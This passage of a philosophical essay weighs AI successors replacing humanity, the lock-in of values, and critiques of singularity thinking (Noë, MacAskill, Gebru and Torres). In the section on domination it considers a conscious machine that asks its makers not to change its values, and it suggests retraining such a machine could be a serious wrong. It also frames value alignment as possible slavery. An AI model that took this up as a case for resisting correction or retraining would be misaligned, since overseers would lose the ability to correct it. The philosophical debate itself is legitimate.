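
The empty world is a more serious loss. Shiller's argument doesn't support the empty world, because he assumes that the successors are conscious. But Sutton's reasons for optimism seem to apply to it fully. Its machines are designed and highly intelligent, and people could call them offspring as easily as any other AI systems. An argument that favours the empty world as much as a flourishing one leaves out something essential. The view that a life's value depends on its intelligence and complexity has the same fault, unless complexity includes experience. Someone who cared only about ending suffering would have no objection to the empty world,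 which is a reason to doubt that ending suffering is all that matters.

People might also mistake the empty world for the alien one. Shiller calls it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created artificial minds. Suppose the human world is worth 1 unit a year, and a machine world would be worth 3 if the machines were conscious and nothing if they weren't. If each would last a million years, expected value favours immediate replacement if the chance of consciousness is above one in three. But replacement can't be undone. Waiting a century would lose at most 200 units, while replacing people with machines that feel nothing would lose a million. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if a century of research would reduce the chance of that mistake by more than about 0.02 percentage points. Even someone who wanted replacement would have a strong reason to postpone it, provided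 people still had the choice.

The cruel world may be the worst of the three, although human values have the most influence there. The machines took their humour and ambition from people, and perhaps their cruelty too. If closeness to humans were what mattered, this world would be the best of the three. Williams would not have to admire it, since he himself found "many things to loathe about human beings". But to explain what is wrong with it, we have to appeal to the suffering of the tormented minds, who may not be human, because loyalty to one's own kind doesn't explain it.

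The displacement of human values is therefore not necessarily a loss. The alien world may be good even though human values have lost nearly all their influence there. An outcome can also be terrible when many human values keep their influence, as in the cruel world.

### Keeping present values for ever

Lock-in would be a danger even if the locked-in values were human. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that sufficiently advanced AI would make it possible to preserve detailed values for millions of years or longer. Computers can store information with error correction, and AI systems could interpret and enforce the stored values. An institution that ran on such systems would not lose its founders' aims when the founders died. If it were also dominant, rivals and rebels could hardly disrupt it.

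In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill warns against locking in present values, because past societies made grave moral mistakes and ours has probably made some too. If somebody had permanently enforced the majority opinion of 1850, women in most countries would never have won the vote. People who are fairly confident of each of their values may still be wrong about at least one. If someone has twenty important moral beliefs, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 36%.

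But values that remain open to change can also change for the worse. One group might lock in its own values while others are still debating. MacAskill recognises that preventing this may itself require some lock-in, such as lasting institutions that protect open debate. These institutions can't be neutral about everything, because they have to decide who may take part and which ways of changing people's minds are fair.

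The danger of locking in a value depends partly on the value. Few people would object if concern for suffering lasted a million years as one value among others. Locking in the special standing of humans is riskier. If Singer is right that species membership doesn't justify giving some interests more weight than others, a system that enforced human priority for a million years would wrong conscious machines throughout that time. Locking in self-government might even be self-defeating, since future people would have had no say in it.

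### Whether giving machines our values is domination

In a commentary published by GBH, an American public broadcaster, the philosopher Alva Noë objects to the idea of giving machines human values, in response to Bostrom's claim that people should make sure superintelligent machines have them. He argues that if machines can't have values, people are only trying to make safe appliances. If they can, they have needs and interests that they understand and act on, so they are persons, and to advocate imposing our values on them is to advocate slavery. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton similarly thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves.

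Noë's dilemma leaves out a third kind of machine. A system could have values in Chalmers's broad sense and pursue them with great skill, yet have no experiences or needs, like the machines in the empty world. Such a system would be much more dangerous than a faulty toaster, but giving it a different goal would not enslave anyone.

If the machines are persons, the objection is stronger, but applies more to some interventions than to others. Giving a machine its first values, as with Carlsmith's Bob, can't override any earlier wishes. Noë may object that a child can reject what its parents taught it, whereas engineers could design a machine that never would. That is a good objection to designing machines to enjoy servitude, but a much weaker one to making them honest or kind. The hardest case is a machine that already has values and asks its makers not to change them. Builders who want to be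 able to correct their systems may have to retrain it anyway. If the machine is a person, this could be a serious wrong even if it makes everyone safer.

Noë concludes that people would have to persuade the machines to care about them, and asks whether the weak can persuade the strong. He suggests that more intelligent machines might also be more reasonable. But that hope requires the independence premise to be false, and the arguments against that premise are too weak for people to rely on for their safety.

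### Whether belief in the singularity displaces present concerns

Other critics think that talk of the singularity is already pushing human concerns aside. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that a group of related ideologies drives the race to build artificial general intelligence. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that promises of utopia and warnings of apocalypse help AI companies concentrate power and avoid responsibility for present harms, such as biased systems and the exploitation of workers. They would prefer engineers to build systems that have a limited, well-defined purpose and can be properly tested.

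Other scholars describe such movements in religious terms, as Tirosh-Samuelson does in the title of *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*. Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, calls transhumanism a modern expression of an ancient wish to transform human life, which people could express only through religion and magic before the Enlightenment. Given this history, the wish seems to be a very human value, whether or not one approves of it.

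The origin of a belief doesn't show whether it is true. Superintelligence may arrive even if a person expects it because he longs for paradise. The five premises need arguments and evidence, but describing the people who accept them doesn't refute them. Still, the origin of these beliefs gives outsiders a reason to check the evidence more carefully, especially when it comes from companies that would profit if people believed it.

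Gebru and Torres's charge also fits some of these writers much better than others. The link to eugenics is most worrying where a writer treats intelligence as a measure of how much a life matters or who should have power. The condition that Chalmers mentions but doesn't endorse and Sutton's cheerful expectation that the most intelligent will take over both come close to this. The link is much less worrying for people who fear displacement, since they mostly want to stop power from passing to whoever is most intelligent. Gebru and Torres could answer that a company can still advertise its system's power by warning that the system is dangerous.

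Whether concern for the future crowds out concern for the present depends on the argument for caring about the future. Suppose the future could contain 10 million billion lives. Reducing the chance of losing them all by one in a billion would save 10 million lives in expectation, which would outweigh almost anything a charity could do for people alive today. Anyone who reasons like this will tend to neglect present people, even if she cares about them.

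The argument about displacement doesn't depend on such numbers. If the growth premise is true and superintelligence will arrive soon, many of the people it would affect are already alive. Much of what would protect them, such as outside inspection and legal liability for AI companies, would also help people whom AI systems are harming now. But time and money are limited, and some choices require putting one group ahead of the other. A government that can afford only one team of inspectors has to choose between having them look for signs that a model would resist correction and having them check whether it is wrongly refusing people welfare payments. If the growth premise is false, inspectors looking for resistance to correction may find little that matters, while people go without money they are owed.
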